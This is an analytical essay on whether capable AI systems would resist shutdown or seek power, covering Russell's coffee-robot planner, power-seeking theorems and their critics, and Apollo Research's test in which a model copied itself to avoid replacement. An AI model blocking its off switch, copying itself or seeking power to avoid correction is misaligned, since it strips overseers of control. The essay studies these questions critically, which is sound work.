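Step 5 is a forecast, but it is nearly true by definition, because a system that people could easily stop would not count as "capable enough". Its substantive claim is that some system will become that capable before people have defences to match. Contests between AI systems and the people guarding against them would provide evidence about this claim, and researchers could score those contests without a theory of desire.

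Only step 4, which begins with "so", remains. In the original wording, it seems to follow almost automatically that a system that *wants* X and knows that shutdown would prevent X will *try* to avoid shutdown. Whether step 4 still follows in the rewritten version depends on details that a small example can show.

### A planner, a switch and a cup of coffee

Stuart Russell made the best-known argument for step 4. In Scientific American, he wrote that a machine sent to fetch coffee will have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch. He argued that this wish to preserve itself follows logically from the fact that the machine can't achieve its purpose "if it is dead", rather than being innate or put there by people.

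Russell gave a more exact version in a public exchange with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that lists the possible states of a small world, the actions available in each state, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. The machine is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human might switch it off, and the machine has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution therefore includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the example contains no hatred, no built-in emotions and no survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

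The argument can be stated without even that last desire by using numbers. A planner is a program that compares plans and carries out the one with the highest score. Suppose one scores each plan by the predicted chance that coffee will be on the desk at noon. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off first and a 0.95 chance of success otherwise, so that plan scores 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. Blocking the switch takes a little time, and that plan scores 0.93. Since 0.93 is higher than 0.76, the planner blocks the switch.

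This calculation involves no desire, only arithmetic that a pocket calculator could do. It has no separate term for the planner staying in operation, so blocking the switch scores well only because of its effect on the coffee.

But a few changes to the example show that the result is less robust than it looks. Each score in the table is the predicted chance of coffee, minus any penalty.

| Change to the example | Leave the switch | Block the switch | Planner's choice |
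|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.76 | 0.93 | Block |
| Penalty of 0.20 for touching the switch | 0.76 | 0.73 | Leave |
| Chance of switch-off is only 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.93 | Leave |
| The planner's model omits the switch | 0.95 | 0.93 | Leave |
| Blocking is not on the list of plans | 0.76 | – | Leave |
| A 0.25 chance that someone notices the blocking and stops the planner | 0.76 | 0.70 | Leave |

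Any penalty for blocking above 0.17, the gap between the two original scores, reverses the choice. So does any chance of switch-off below about 0.02, because blocking takes time and so small a risk isn't worth the delay. In Russell's version, the machine presses its button however small the risk, because pressing it has no downside. When the model omits the switch, the planner overestimates its chance of success and leaves the switch alone, because it calculates that blocking would only lower that chance by two percentage points.

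Step 4 therefore needs several conditions that were left unstated in the phrase "wants coffee". The system's model has to include the switch and connect it to the outcome. Someone has to be likely enough to use the switch. The system has to have some way of interfering with the switch, and its scoring must not penalize that interference heavily. The plan that interferes has to score at least as high as any other, and the system has to act on the ranking. A planner that accepted the first plan to score above 0.7 would leave the switch alone if the first such plan didn't involve interfering with it.

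Readers who hear that a machine wants coffee tend to assume it meets these conditions, because a person who wanted something badly would usually meet most of them. People know that others can stop them, can think of ways to prevent it, and are not limited to a fixed list of moves. Deep Blue met almost none of the conditions, which is why it did nothing about an overturned board. Engineers can investigate whether a particular system meets each condition without deciding whether it has a mind.

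### Safeguards and their gaps

Much of the reply to Russell in that exchange amounts to changing one of these numbers. LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and compared this to building cars without brakes. In the example, the penalty for touching the switch is a safeguard term. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, similarly said that a well-designed machine would understand that coffee isn't worth killing anyone for.

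Russell replied that he had only claimed that interference was optimal in the problem as he defined it, and that changing the problem doesn't refute the claim. He is right, but the claim alone doesn't show how often real systems will face such a problem. For that, he relied on a separate argument about how people build AI. As IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* sets it out, the standard approach requires people to give a machine a fixed objective, which they are unable to specify completely and correctly.

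The coffee planner shows why a penalty might not be enough. Suppose it can also lock the door of the room containing the switch, which takes slightly longer and scores 0.92. The penalty for touching the switch doesn't apply to locking the door, so the planner locks it. The designers can add a penalty for locking doors, but then they have to think of the next route around the penalties. Richard Mallah, who also took part in the exchange, said there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that people have strong economic reasons to sell AI before they get it right.

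LeCun replied that people can add new terms to an objective when unforeseen behaviour appears, as societies do with laws, and that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks when that objective caused problems. Russell took the same episode as proof of his view, because a competent company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. Both are partly right, since the objective was wrong and people were able to replace it. But a program that ranks posts has no way to interfere with the engineers who change its objective, so its failure to resist is weak evidence about a system that could interfere.

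LeCun's most specific objection was that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to protect itself and anyone can turn it off. This is true of a planner with a single delivery to make. But suppose it scores plans by the expected number of coffees delivered at noon over five working days, with a 0.2 chance each morning that someone switches it off for good. Leaving the switch alone now scores about 2.55 coffees, while blocking it once, on Monday, scores 4.73. A one-off penalty of 0.5 was more than enough to prevent interference for one cup, but now the penalty would have to exceed 2.17. Interference gains more over a longer horizon, so designers who set the penalty for a short job would have to reset it for a long one.

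The neuroscientist Tony Zador asked why the drastic plan should be the best one. He said a robot that attacks people risks retaliation and might face other robots built to protect them. If it were powerful enough not to worry about that, he argued, it would have endless other ways to stay switched on. He compared the killer robot to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is a solution but hardly the natural one. The coffee planner example partly supports him. If the planner can ask people to leave the switch alone until noon, and that cuts the chance of a switch-off to 0.01, asking scores 0.94, which is higher than blocking. Blocking also becomes a bad plan if the chance of retaliation is above about 0.18.

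But one of Zador's own examples of a gentler plan was an impenetrable force field around the off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things people are trying to avoid. Step 4 can come true without violence, and if retaliation is what holds the planner back, that works only while people are strong enough to retaliate.

Russell's preferred remedy is to change what the machine scores. His lecture slides describe a robot whose goal is to satisfy human preferences, but which is uncertain what they are and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. Such a robot has reason to let people switch it off. In the coffee example, suppose that people switch the planner off only when they don't want the coffee, and that unwanted coffee scores nothing. Blocking the switch then scores 0.93 × 0.8, or 0.74. Leaving it alone scores 0.76, so the planner does that.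 The margin is small and depends on people using the switch for good reasons. If half of the switch-offs were accidents, blocking would score 0.84 and the planner would go back to blocking.

### Why people who fetch coffee don't seize resources

Melanie Mitchell rejects the argument at an earlier point. She replied to Hinton that people who fetch coffee don't try to secure the world's resources. She told Quanta Magazine that many people assume an agent would do this because it seems "rational", but that humans don't operate that way.

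She is right about humans, and that refutes the claim that intelligence by itself leads to seizing resources. It doesn't refute the coffee calculation, because almost every number in it would be different for a person fetching coffee. Hardly anyone tries to stop a colleague on the way to the kitchen, so the risk of being stopped is usually below the 0.02 at which blocking becomes worthwhile. More resources would barely help either. People do take small steps of this kind, such as bringing a wallet or checking that the café is open, but they stop there because nothing further is worth the effort.

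Thorstad writes that money would serve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might compromise on these now and then, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a large gain. In functional terms, his choices depend on many scores at once, and robbing a bank does badly on most of them. Thorstad concludes that defenders of the danger argument have to show not only that power would be useful to AI systems, but also that the systems would give so little weight to everything else that they would disempower humanity to get it.

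This is a strong objection to step 4 as a general claim, and an even stronger one to the step from blocking a switch to taking over the world. The planner that blocks the switch already has a 0.93 chance of delivering its coffee, so all the resources on Earth could add at most 0.07. Almost any drawback would outweigh such a small gain, but the planner's score, as described, counts only the chance of delivery. If buying the building raised that chance to 0.931, the planner would buy it. People would accept the slightly lower chance of getting coffee to keep their savings.

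So Mitchell's office worker and Russell's robot differ in the constraints that nobody mentions when asking for coffee. Russell agrees that these are essential. He told the NZ Herald that asking for a cup of tea doesn't mean "you can mow down all the other people at Starbucks" to reach the front of the queue, and that machines must know there are other things people care about. He and Mitchell disagree about whether intelligence brings such constraints with it. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task couldn't count as superhumanly intelligent.

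Like Pinker's dam controller, the planner could predict what people would object to without acting on it. Even a perfect prediction that its owner would be appalled to find the switch blocked would change its choice only if the owner was likely to unblock it, or if the owner's approval counted in the score. Mitchell could reply that any system able to model people so well would have learned to value what they value. That is possible, but it is a claim about how systems learn, and calling the system "intelligent" doesn't establish it.

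Thorstad offers some evidence on her side. Russell once imagined a superintelligent machine that gives everyone tumours because that is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best model, to suppose it was such a machine and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours. It refused, explaining that its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. GPT-4o filled in constraints that the request left unstated, as people do. This counts against the idea that designers must spell out every constraint by hand. It is weaker evidence about what an AI system would do, because GPT-4o was describing a choice, not making one, and doing that well requires only a good model of people.

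Mitchell, following the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, says that people who imagine a single-minded machine are picturing a big corporation, which pursues shareholder value at all costs and could destroy the world in the process. Chiang describes capitalism as a machine that will do whatever it takes to prevent people from turning it off. Mitchell means the comparison as a criticism of a fantasy, but her opponents can also use it as an example, much as Omohundro used companies to show that his argument doesn't depend on feelings. The example is imperfect, because corporations consist of people who do have desires.

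### When "maximizes" means nothing

The coffee planner ranks plans by a single score because the example was set up that way. Proponents of the danger argument have sometimes used what they call coherence arguments to try to show that any sufficiently capable system will behave like this. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea, tea to juice and juice to coffee, and will pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. Anyone can trade it round the circle and leave it with the same drink and three pence less. According to these arguments, an agent can best avoid such losses by assigning consistent numerical values to the things it cares about and maximising their expected sum. A superintelligent system would presumably avoid such losses, and so would maximise something.

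The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion has almost no content. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his reasoning in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So the fact that a system maximises a utility function doesn't show that it is goal-directed.

The first premise is easy to prove. For any policy, meaning a rule that gives a system's action in each situation, we can define a utility function that awards one point whenever the system does what the policy prescribes and nothing otherwise. The policy earns every available point, so it maximises the function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point with a creature that just twitches. Similarly, a broken coffee machine maximises a function that awards a point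 for every minute it makes no coffee.

Such a function gives no reason to expect resistance to being switched off. The twitching creature earns points for following its rule, and it won't guard its power supply in order to twitch for longer unless the rule already includes that. The function can't be used to predict behaviour either, because writing it down requires already knowing the whole policy. If the danger argument moved from "every system maximises something" to "every system will protect its ability to get what it maximises", it would equivocate on "maximises" just as critics suspect it does on "want". An argument can therefore still equivocate after the mental words are removed.

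The rewritten step 1 avoids this problem as long as its wording is applied strictly. It requires an outcome X that an observer can name in advance and that isn't just a record of the system's own actions, and it requires the system to select actions because of what its model predicts about X. An observer can test this by moving the desk to another floor. The planner changes its route because the old one no longer raises the chance of coffee on the desk. The twitching creature keeps twitching, and an observer can still describe it as maximising something only by rewriting its utility function after every movement.

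Shah's objection shows that mathematics about consistent preferences can't establish that AI systems will have goals. It leaves open whether they will, so the case has to come from facts about what people build and how they train it. The comment that summarises his reasoning calls it technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The AI Impacts essay also accepts that any behaviour can count as maximising something, but argues that a force still pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour, because a system that already has some goals but keeps undermining them through inconsistency would achieve them better if it became more consistent.

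### Useful systems without strong goals

The strength of that force matters a great deal, as Katja Grace, who also wrote the AI Impacts essay, pointed out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argues that "goal-directedness" covers several different things, and that the kind which is useful or which training favours may not be the kind that makes a machine dangerous. She also doubts that a system correcting its own inconsistencies would reliably become more consistent. Suppose that it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, it might decide to value the two equally, but its preferences would still be circular.

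Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for a machine that pushes towards some outcome without consistently maximising anything. Every real system is one to some degree, since no physical machine can do the computation that perfect maximisation would take. She describes a range from an ordinary thermostat, through one that also controls the windows, to one that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. A machine near the lower end might consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". If its designers chose the reflexes well, it could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to tidy or coming any closer to consistent maximisation.

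A machine like that satisfies only part of the rewritten step 1. It raises the chance of a tidy house, but it doesn't select its movements by predicting their effects. It therefore won't find a way around an obstacle its designers never considered, and it certainly won't discover that the owner switching it off would be such an obstacle. Someone watching it on an ordinary day would say it was trying to tidy the house, and would have no reason to expect anything else from it.

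Grace argues that companies have reasons to prefer systems of this sort. If strong maximisers tend to cause disasters when people get the objective slightly wrong, weaker ones will tend to cause smaller unwelcome surprises, which customers won't like either. Employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. The level of goal-directedness that sells best would then be well below the maximum, though probably higher than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. She imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable by making plans and forecasting demand, but don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because nobody designed them to behave that way.

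She adds that the outcomes have to lie far enough in the future. Someone who cares most about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend that time raising money to invest in better chess-playing. People often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred, so the economic reasons for building machines with very distant goals may be limited. A horizon of a few years might still be long enough for a capable system to benefit from more resources, as the planner gained a good deal from extending its horizon from one day to five.

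Grace described one possible future in which demand was mostly for systems that turn an input into an output, such as the text and image generators of 2022, and little was for systems that bring about outcomes in the world. Companies now sell agents that carry out plans over many steps, so that future has not arrived. This does not refute her broader argument, because an agent can carry out a long plan without searching for every possible advantage.

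The difficulty of the work is a bigger problem for Grace's argument than the number of agents. Designers can give a machine good reflexes for tidying a house because they know how to tidy one, but nobody can write down in advance the steps that cure an uncured disease. Grace herself says that a machine made of reflexes shouldn't be expected to find new and strange routes to its outcome. People who want such results will have to build systems that search for routes nobody has thought of, and some of those routes may involve acquiring money or computing power, or disabling an off switch. Whether the systems take them depends on what else counts toward their scores. Grace said she didn't know what kind of entity machine learning most naturally produces, and guessed that the systems of 2022 were closer to bundles of reflexes.

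## Do the mathematical results on power-seeking settle the matter?

The coffee planner blocks its switch to bring about one particular outcome, whereas step 3 of the danger argument is about most outcomes. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to count outcomes. The version published in 2021 cites Pinker and Mitchell among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking machines come from anthropomorphism. It argues that the tendency comes from the structure of an agent's environment, and its proofs refer only to states, actions and numbers.

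### States, policies and power

The setting is a Markov decision process, the kind of toy world Russell used for his coffee robot. A reward function gives each state a number, and Turner and colleagues study what happens across all possible reward functions instead of choosing one. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns more. A discount rate determines how much later rewards count. The results on shutdown concern agents that maximize their average reward over an endless run.

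A policy is a list of instructions, such as "in state 1, go left", that someone could print on a card, so an optimal policy doesn't have to belong to anything that thinks. If every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal.

In the paper, a state's power is how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions if it acted optimally for each. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, it gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4. (The full definition also leaves out the starting state's reward, which the agent can't affect, and rescales the total to keep it finite.) An action "seeks" more power than another if it leads, on average,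 to states with at least as much power.

### Twenty-four rankings

Suppose a machine has two possible first actions. One shuts it down for good. The other takes it to a junction, from which it can move to end state A, B or C and stay there. Over an endless run, only the end state affects the average reward, so the optimal policy leads to whichever of the four end states (shutdown, A, B or C) has the highest reward.

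There are 24 ways to rank four end states. Shutdown comes first in 6 of them, and A, B or C comes first in the other 18. The optimal policy therefore avoids shutdown in three quarters of the rankings.

Turner and colleagues prove the general result by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best end state, exchanging shutdown's reward with A's gives a new function whose optimal policy goes to A. Each reward function that favours shutdown has its own counterpart of this kind, so those that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that don't. In the example, three times as many favour other end states, because the swap also works with B and C.

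The paper compares this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function, which shutdown can never win. "Most" means that at least as many rearrangements favour staying on as favour shutting down. The proof applies to the rearrangements of any reward function, so it does not assume that rewards are uniform or independent.

A, B and C also each fail to come first in 18 of the 24 rankings, so the count doesn't single out shutdown. The theorem behind the shutdown result covers any single state in which an agent could stay forever. For example, a robot that maximises its average reward tends not to stay forever at the exact centre of a room. But the robot can cross the centre and carry on, whereas it can't pass through shutdown on the way to something else. A policy that tends not to end in shutdown therefore tends not to enter it at all.

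The paper's most familiar example is Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game is over, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes possible. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore make it optimal not to run straight into a ghost, although few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

This result is proved for optimal policies over a set of reward functions, and it makes step 3 precise for one kind of environment. Applying it to a real AI system requires assuming that the system's policy is close to optimal and that its goals resemble a random draw from the possibilities. For the rewritten step 1, the system would also have to represent the reward as an outcome and choose actions by predicting their effect on it, which a card printed with the right instructions doesn't do.

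Turner and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, though they expect their key conclusions to generalise. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some rearrangements are more likely than others. They also write that they do not yet formally understand when policies that seek power, in their sense, tend to disempower other agents.

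### "Seek" as a defined term

The technical meaning of "seek" in the paper's title, given above, is quite different from the everyday one. The definition requires only "at least as much power", so if a machine faces two equally bad dead ends, each action counts as seeking more power than the other. We wouldn't ordinarily say that a person choosing between two such dead ends was seeking power.

Suppose someone argues that optimal policies tend to seek power, that whatever seeks power will fight to keep it, and that advanced AI will therefore fight to keep its power. The first premise is true in the defined sense. The second is plausible if seeking power means having a persistent motive that leads the seeker to try new means when the old ones fail. A card that reads "go to the junction" seeks power in the defined sense, but if someone walled off the junction, the card wouldn't help anyone find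 a way round. The argument therefore equivocates on "seek", much as Christiano's four lines did on "want".

The theorem itself doesn't settle the matter. If the model lists resisting deactivation among the agent's possible actions, and resisting keeps more end states within reach, the count applies directly to resistance. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents with optimal policies would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible". This follows for optimal policies in suitable environments, whatever the agent's motives. The word "seek" becomes misleading when a reader applies the conclusion to systems whose policies may not be optimal and assumes that a drive for power will make them behave the same way.

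A definition can also fail in the opposite way, by making the result trivial. Early on, Turner reported in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that one of the links he had shown between power and instrumental convergence was "a bit tautological", because both sides of the equation implicitly depended on the same variable, and he softened his earlier wording.

The later results don't have that problem. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions and the second for two thirds, because for many goals the higher-power state is a detour. Since actions that lead to more power can be optimal less often, a proof is needed to show when seeking power tends to be optimal.

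### Whose reward functions are "most"?

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) distinguishes Bostrom's thesis, that power would be useful and that agents will pursue it, from a stronger claim called Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The stronger claim is that a wide range of agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The danger argument depends on this claim, and Thorstad concludes that the power-seeking theorems have not adequately supported it.

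One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorems support a different premise. Thorstad reads the shutdown result as a reply to people who say they could simply switch off a system that was trying to disempower them, which would mean it assumes the alarming goal. This seems to understate the result, which covers agents with any goals, including harmless ones. In the five-step argument, avoiding shutdown is already half of step 4. But Thorstad is right about the degree of power involved, because a policy can avoid one shutdown state without taking control of anything else. The paper's further suggestion, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, is a conjecture.

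Another objection concerns how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. Suppose the machine in the example could enter a Dreamland with ten such states instead of shutting down. There are now 13 end states, and one of the ten Dreamland states comes first in 10/13 of the rankings, or about 77 percent. The machine now tends to enter Dreamland, by the same kind of count that made it avoid shutdown.

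Both conclusions are a problem for anyone who uses the theorem to predict what machines will do. If machines really would choose Dreamland, engineers have an easy way to prevent power-seeking. If a sophisticated machine would regard ten ways of counting sheep as much the same, and little different from being switched off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do. The second conclusion is more believable. The proof still holds, but the figure of "three quarters" depends partly on how finely the modeller divided the alternatives.

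The objection that bears most directly on motives concerns the word "most". Suppose a machine gives shutdown the highest reward, so it shuts down. It would have stayed on under 18 other rankings, but it doesn't have those rankings, so they don't influence it. In the 2026 paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad calls such facts "motivationally inert". They could matter only by showing that the machine might easily have turned out differently.

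Thorstad tests this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Thorstad values the four outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to reassign those values, 18 favour one of the crimes, the same number as in the shutdown example. But Thorstad's chance of preferring to help was much higher than one in four, because upbringing and moral learning made that preference far more likely than the others. Adding more crimes would hardly change that.

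The comparison shows that a count of rankings is not a probability. It doesn't show that training will shape machines as reliably as upbringing shapes people, which proponents of the danger argument deny in step 2. The count measures how specific the designers' target is. If they want the machine to prefer shutdown, 6 of the 24 rankings put shutdown first. With 99 end states beyond the junction, only one ranking in a hundred does. This smaller share matters a great deal unless the designers can reliably train the preference they want.

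Turner and Prasad Tadepalli suggest how the mathematics might cover aiming too. In a 2022 follow-up quoted by Thorstad (2024), they speculate that different settings of the reward function would train different internal goals into an agent. If so, they write, advanced reinforcement learning at scale would, for most settings, train policies that tend to seek power. Thorstad replies that this claim goes well beyond what the formal results establish and needs its own argument. Thorstad also objects to treating a machine as clever enough to defeat humanity while modelling its thinking with rewards attached to states, a method that captures only a small part of human thinking.

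### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what follows if a machine's goals are a random draw. The example is a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign values to complete ways the world might turn out. Gallow points out that most technology has desires only "loosely and metaphorically", and that a machine trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than anything else, but sets both doubts aside for the sake of argument.

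In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia's random desires are as likely to favour one as the other, however useful one may look. Likewise, if the machine had to choose between shutdown and A alone, each would come out ahead in 12 of the 24 rankings. Going to the junction has an advantage only because it leaves three end states open.

Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to choose actions that allow more choices later. But a bias towards having more choices is not the same as a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Playing opens up many more possible futures, so if her desires are drawn at random, she is more likely to pull the trigger, other things being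 equal.

Gallow finds no general bias towards resources, technology or self-improvement. The results of self-improvement are hard to predict, so the bias against leaving things to chance may even count against self-improvement. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "some grains of truth" but is "mostly false", and that these biases do not on their own make catastrophe the default outcome. Even where a bias exists, it may be weak. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

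One of the three biases is also in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow also identifies an equivocation that doesn't involve a mental verb like "want". People often say that a machine "will be incentivised" to gain something and infer that it will probably try to. "Will be incentivised" can mean that having the thing would be useful, or that pursuing it would be rational given the costs, risks and alternatives. Gallow calls this a motte-and-bailey, because the first meaning is easier to defend but only the second predicts behaviour. For example, the coffee planner leaves its off switch alone when the chance of being switched off is only 0.01, although having the switch blocked would still be useful.

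Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a similar problem about the word "promote". Arguments like Bostrom's depend on the claim that certain means promote an agent's goals, so they need an account of what it is to promote a goal. One possible account is that promoting a goal makes it more likely to be achieved, and the rewritten steps rely on this account.

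### When power can be ranked

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is more favourable to the thesis. Tarsney models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome, and assumes that it maximises expected utility. Nothing is known about which outcomes the agent values, except that it doesn't value them all equally. One position in the tree gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

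If one position offers every such range that another offers, and more, a random agent is more likely than not to prefer it. If the position widens the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly prefer it and will accept some risk to get there. Survival usually counts as more power in this sense, because a living agent can do nothing, which gives it roughly what a dead one gets, or it can do other things. This is compatible with Gallow's roulette, where risking death happens to be the way to keep more choices open.

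Most real actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what random agents tend to prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can have either a veto or a boost. The veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost lets the agent give one outcome a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

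| What the agent values | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost | Preferred power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes at 1, one at 0 | 1 | 5/6 | Veto |
| One outcome at 1, three at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Boost |

An agent that finds only one outcome bad would prefer the power to veto an outcome, while an agent that finds only one outcome good would prefer the power to make an outcome more likely. Neither option can be called "more power" in a sense that would predict both choices. Predicting what agents will tend to choose therefore requires knowing what kind of values they are likely to have.

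Absolute power is the exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have nothing to gain by being in any other position, whatever it valued. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more about machines with a good chance of such power than about machines in a world of many rivals, where pursuing power is risky and means giving up other things they might want. Step 4 of the danger argument therefore depends partly on step 5, because how attractive power is to a system depends on how likely the system is to get it.

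Even absolute power need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each defer to whatever any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody has lost anything. One agent's power comes at another's expense when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney defends "a non-trivial grain of truth", but leaves open when that happens and does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

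Gallow and Tarsney therefore disagree less than they appear to. Both find that keeping options open is useful to agents with random goals, but neither finds that this alone predicts a takeover. Tarsney adds that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. That is a fair point about the stakes, but the theorems don't establish that probability, which would have to come from facts about how people train such agents.

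### Turner's warnings about words

Turner later became a sharp critic of the vocabulary people use to discuss such results. His essay *Dreams of AI alignment* begins from McDermott's complaint about wishful mnemonics and lists terms that he thinks bring unearned meaning into arguments about AI. The list includes "optimal" and "power-seeking", and the title of his own paper, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, uses the first and a form of the second.

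The theorems also use the word "reward", which has several meanings. In the theorems, a reward function determines which policies count as optimal. In reinforcement learning, reward is the score that training uses to reinforce what the system has just done. In everyday speech, a reward is something its recipient wants. Turner objects that the everyday sense makes people picture a system that finds the score attractive. In his view, saying that AI systems "are incentivized to" do something by the reward used in training reverses cause and effect, because the reward changes the system, and the system probably won't aim at the reward.

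This warning applies directly to the theorems. Someone could move from "the optimal policy for this reward function avoids shutdown" to "a system trained with this reward will want the reward, and so will avoid shutdown". That inference takes the reward, which the theorems use to measure policies, and treats it as something the system desires. To justify the inference without relying on the word "want", one would have to show that training produces a nearly optimal policy, or that it leaves the system with the reward as its goal.

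Turner also wrote that much of the case for accidents with advanced AI "comes down to a set of subtle word games". Greenblatt disputed this in the discussion of *Dreams of AI alignment*. He agreed that many of the terms are suggestive, but argued that bad terminology is only weak evidence that the case for risk depends on it. Turner replied that he hadn't meant the essay to support the stronger claim, though he did believe it.

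The researcher Ajeya Cotra described a scenario in which an AI system trained by reinforcement learning becomes so powerful that a coup is the action that would earn it the most reward. Turner thought a substantial part of the case rested on word games. One comment was that Cotra relies heavily on the word "reward", and that without it, it is harder to justify singling out any particular guess about a trained system's long-term goals. Greenblatt disagreed, saying the argument would still hold if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Cotra's scenario does remain possible with that replacement. But training might produce several kinds of system, and the longer phrase gives no reason to expect one that has learned to pursue whatever led to reinforcement rather than one of the others.

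## Do present AI systems have the kind of goals the argument needs?

Mathematical results about randomly chosen goals can't show what training produces in a system, so the danger argument also needs evidence from existing systems. In particular, it needs evidence of persistent goals, which operators can't simply reset. When reading an experiment, it helps to ask what set the target, whether the behaviour keeps tracking it when something gets in the way, and whether it persists when the instructions change. The last two questions are separate because a system can work around many obstacles to reach a target it was given in its instructions, then drop that target as soon as it is given another.

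### Hinton's chatbot and its instructions

According to Quanta Magazine, the transcripts behind Geoffrey Hinton's story of a chatbot that copied itself come from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo's researchers told the model that its goal was to advance renewable energy around the world in the long term, that nothing else mattered, and that it should repeat the goal at every step. They also planted a company email. It explained that the company had lost interest in renewable energy and was shutting the model down, and it spelled out how the model might copy itself to the new server. (Hinton said he had based his remarks on a paragraph in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a document describing the model's training and tests.)

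The researchers therefore set the goal and nearly supplied the method too. The model did keep pursuing the goal when faced with its own replacement. But the test is ambiguous about persistence, because the company's wishes changed while the order to ignore everything else stayed in force. A model that just followed the most emphatic instruction would have behaved the same way. Running the scenario again with different goals, or with none, would help to separate the explanations. If the model copied itself for the sake of whatever goal it was given, survival would be only a means to that goal. For Hinton's "like we do" to hold, the model would have to copy itself even when no goal was at stake.

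*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses the term "emergence misattribution" for the mistake of crediting a model with an objective that the prompt assigned to a role. Shkolnikov compares such a model to a person reading out a misleading script. The script may deceive the listener, but the plan came from whoever wrote it. This comparison fits Apollo's test fairly well, although the model had to work out more for itself than someone reading aloud. Shkolnikov also grants that such behaviour can do harm whatever its origin, as old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers. The test supports step 4 of the danger argument on a small scale, since a system with an emphatic goal and information that it would be replaced acted to prevent its replacement. It does not support the stronger reading of step 1, on which the goal outlasts the prompt.

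Ezequiel Di Paolo sets a much higher bar by requiring something like a living body. He imagines a robot whose skills fade without use and which overheats when it uses them, so it might ask to put a job off until tomorrow. No present AI system is much like this. But the danger argument requires only that a system seek survival as a means to some other goal, and a program can copy itself to another server without anything like a body.

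### Sixteen models in a simulated office

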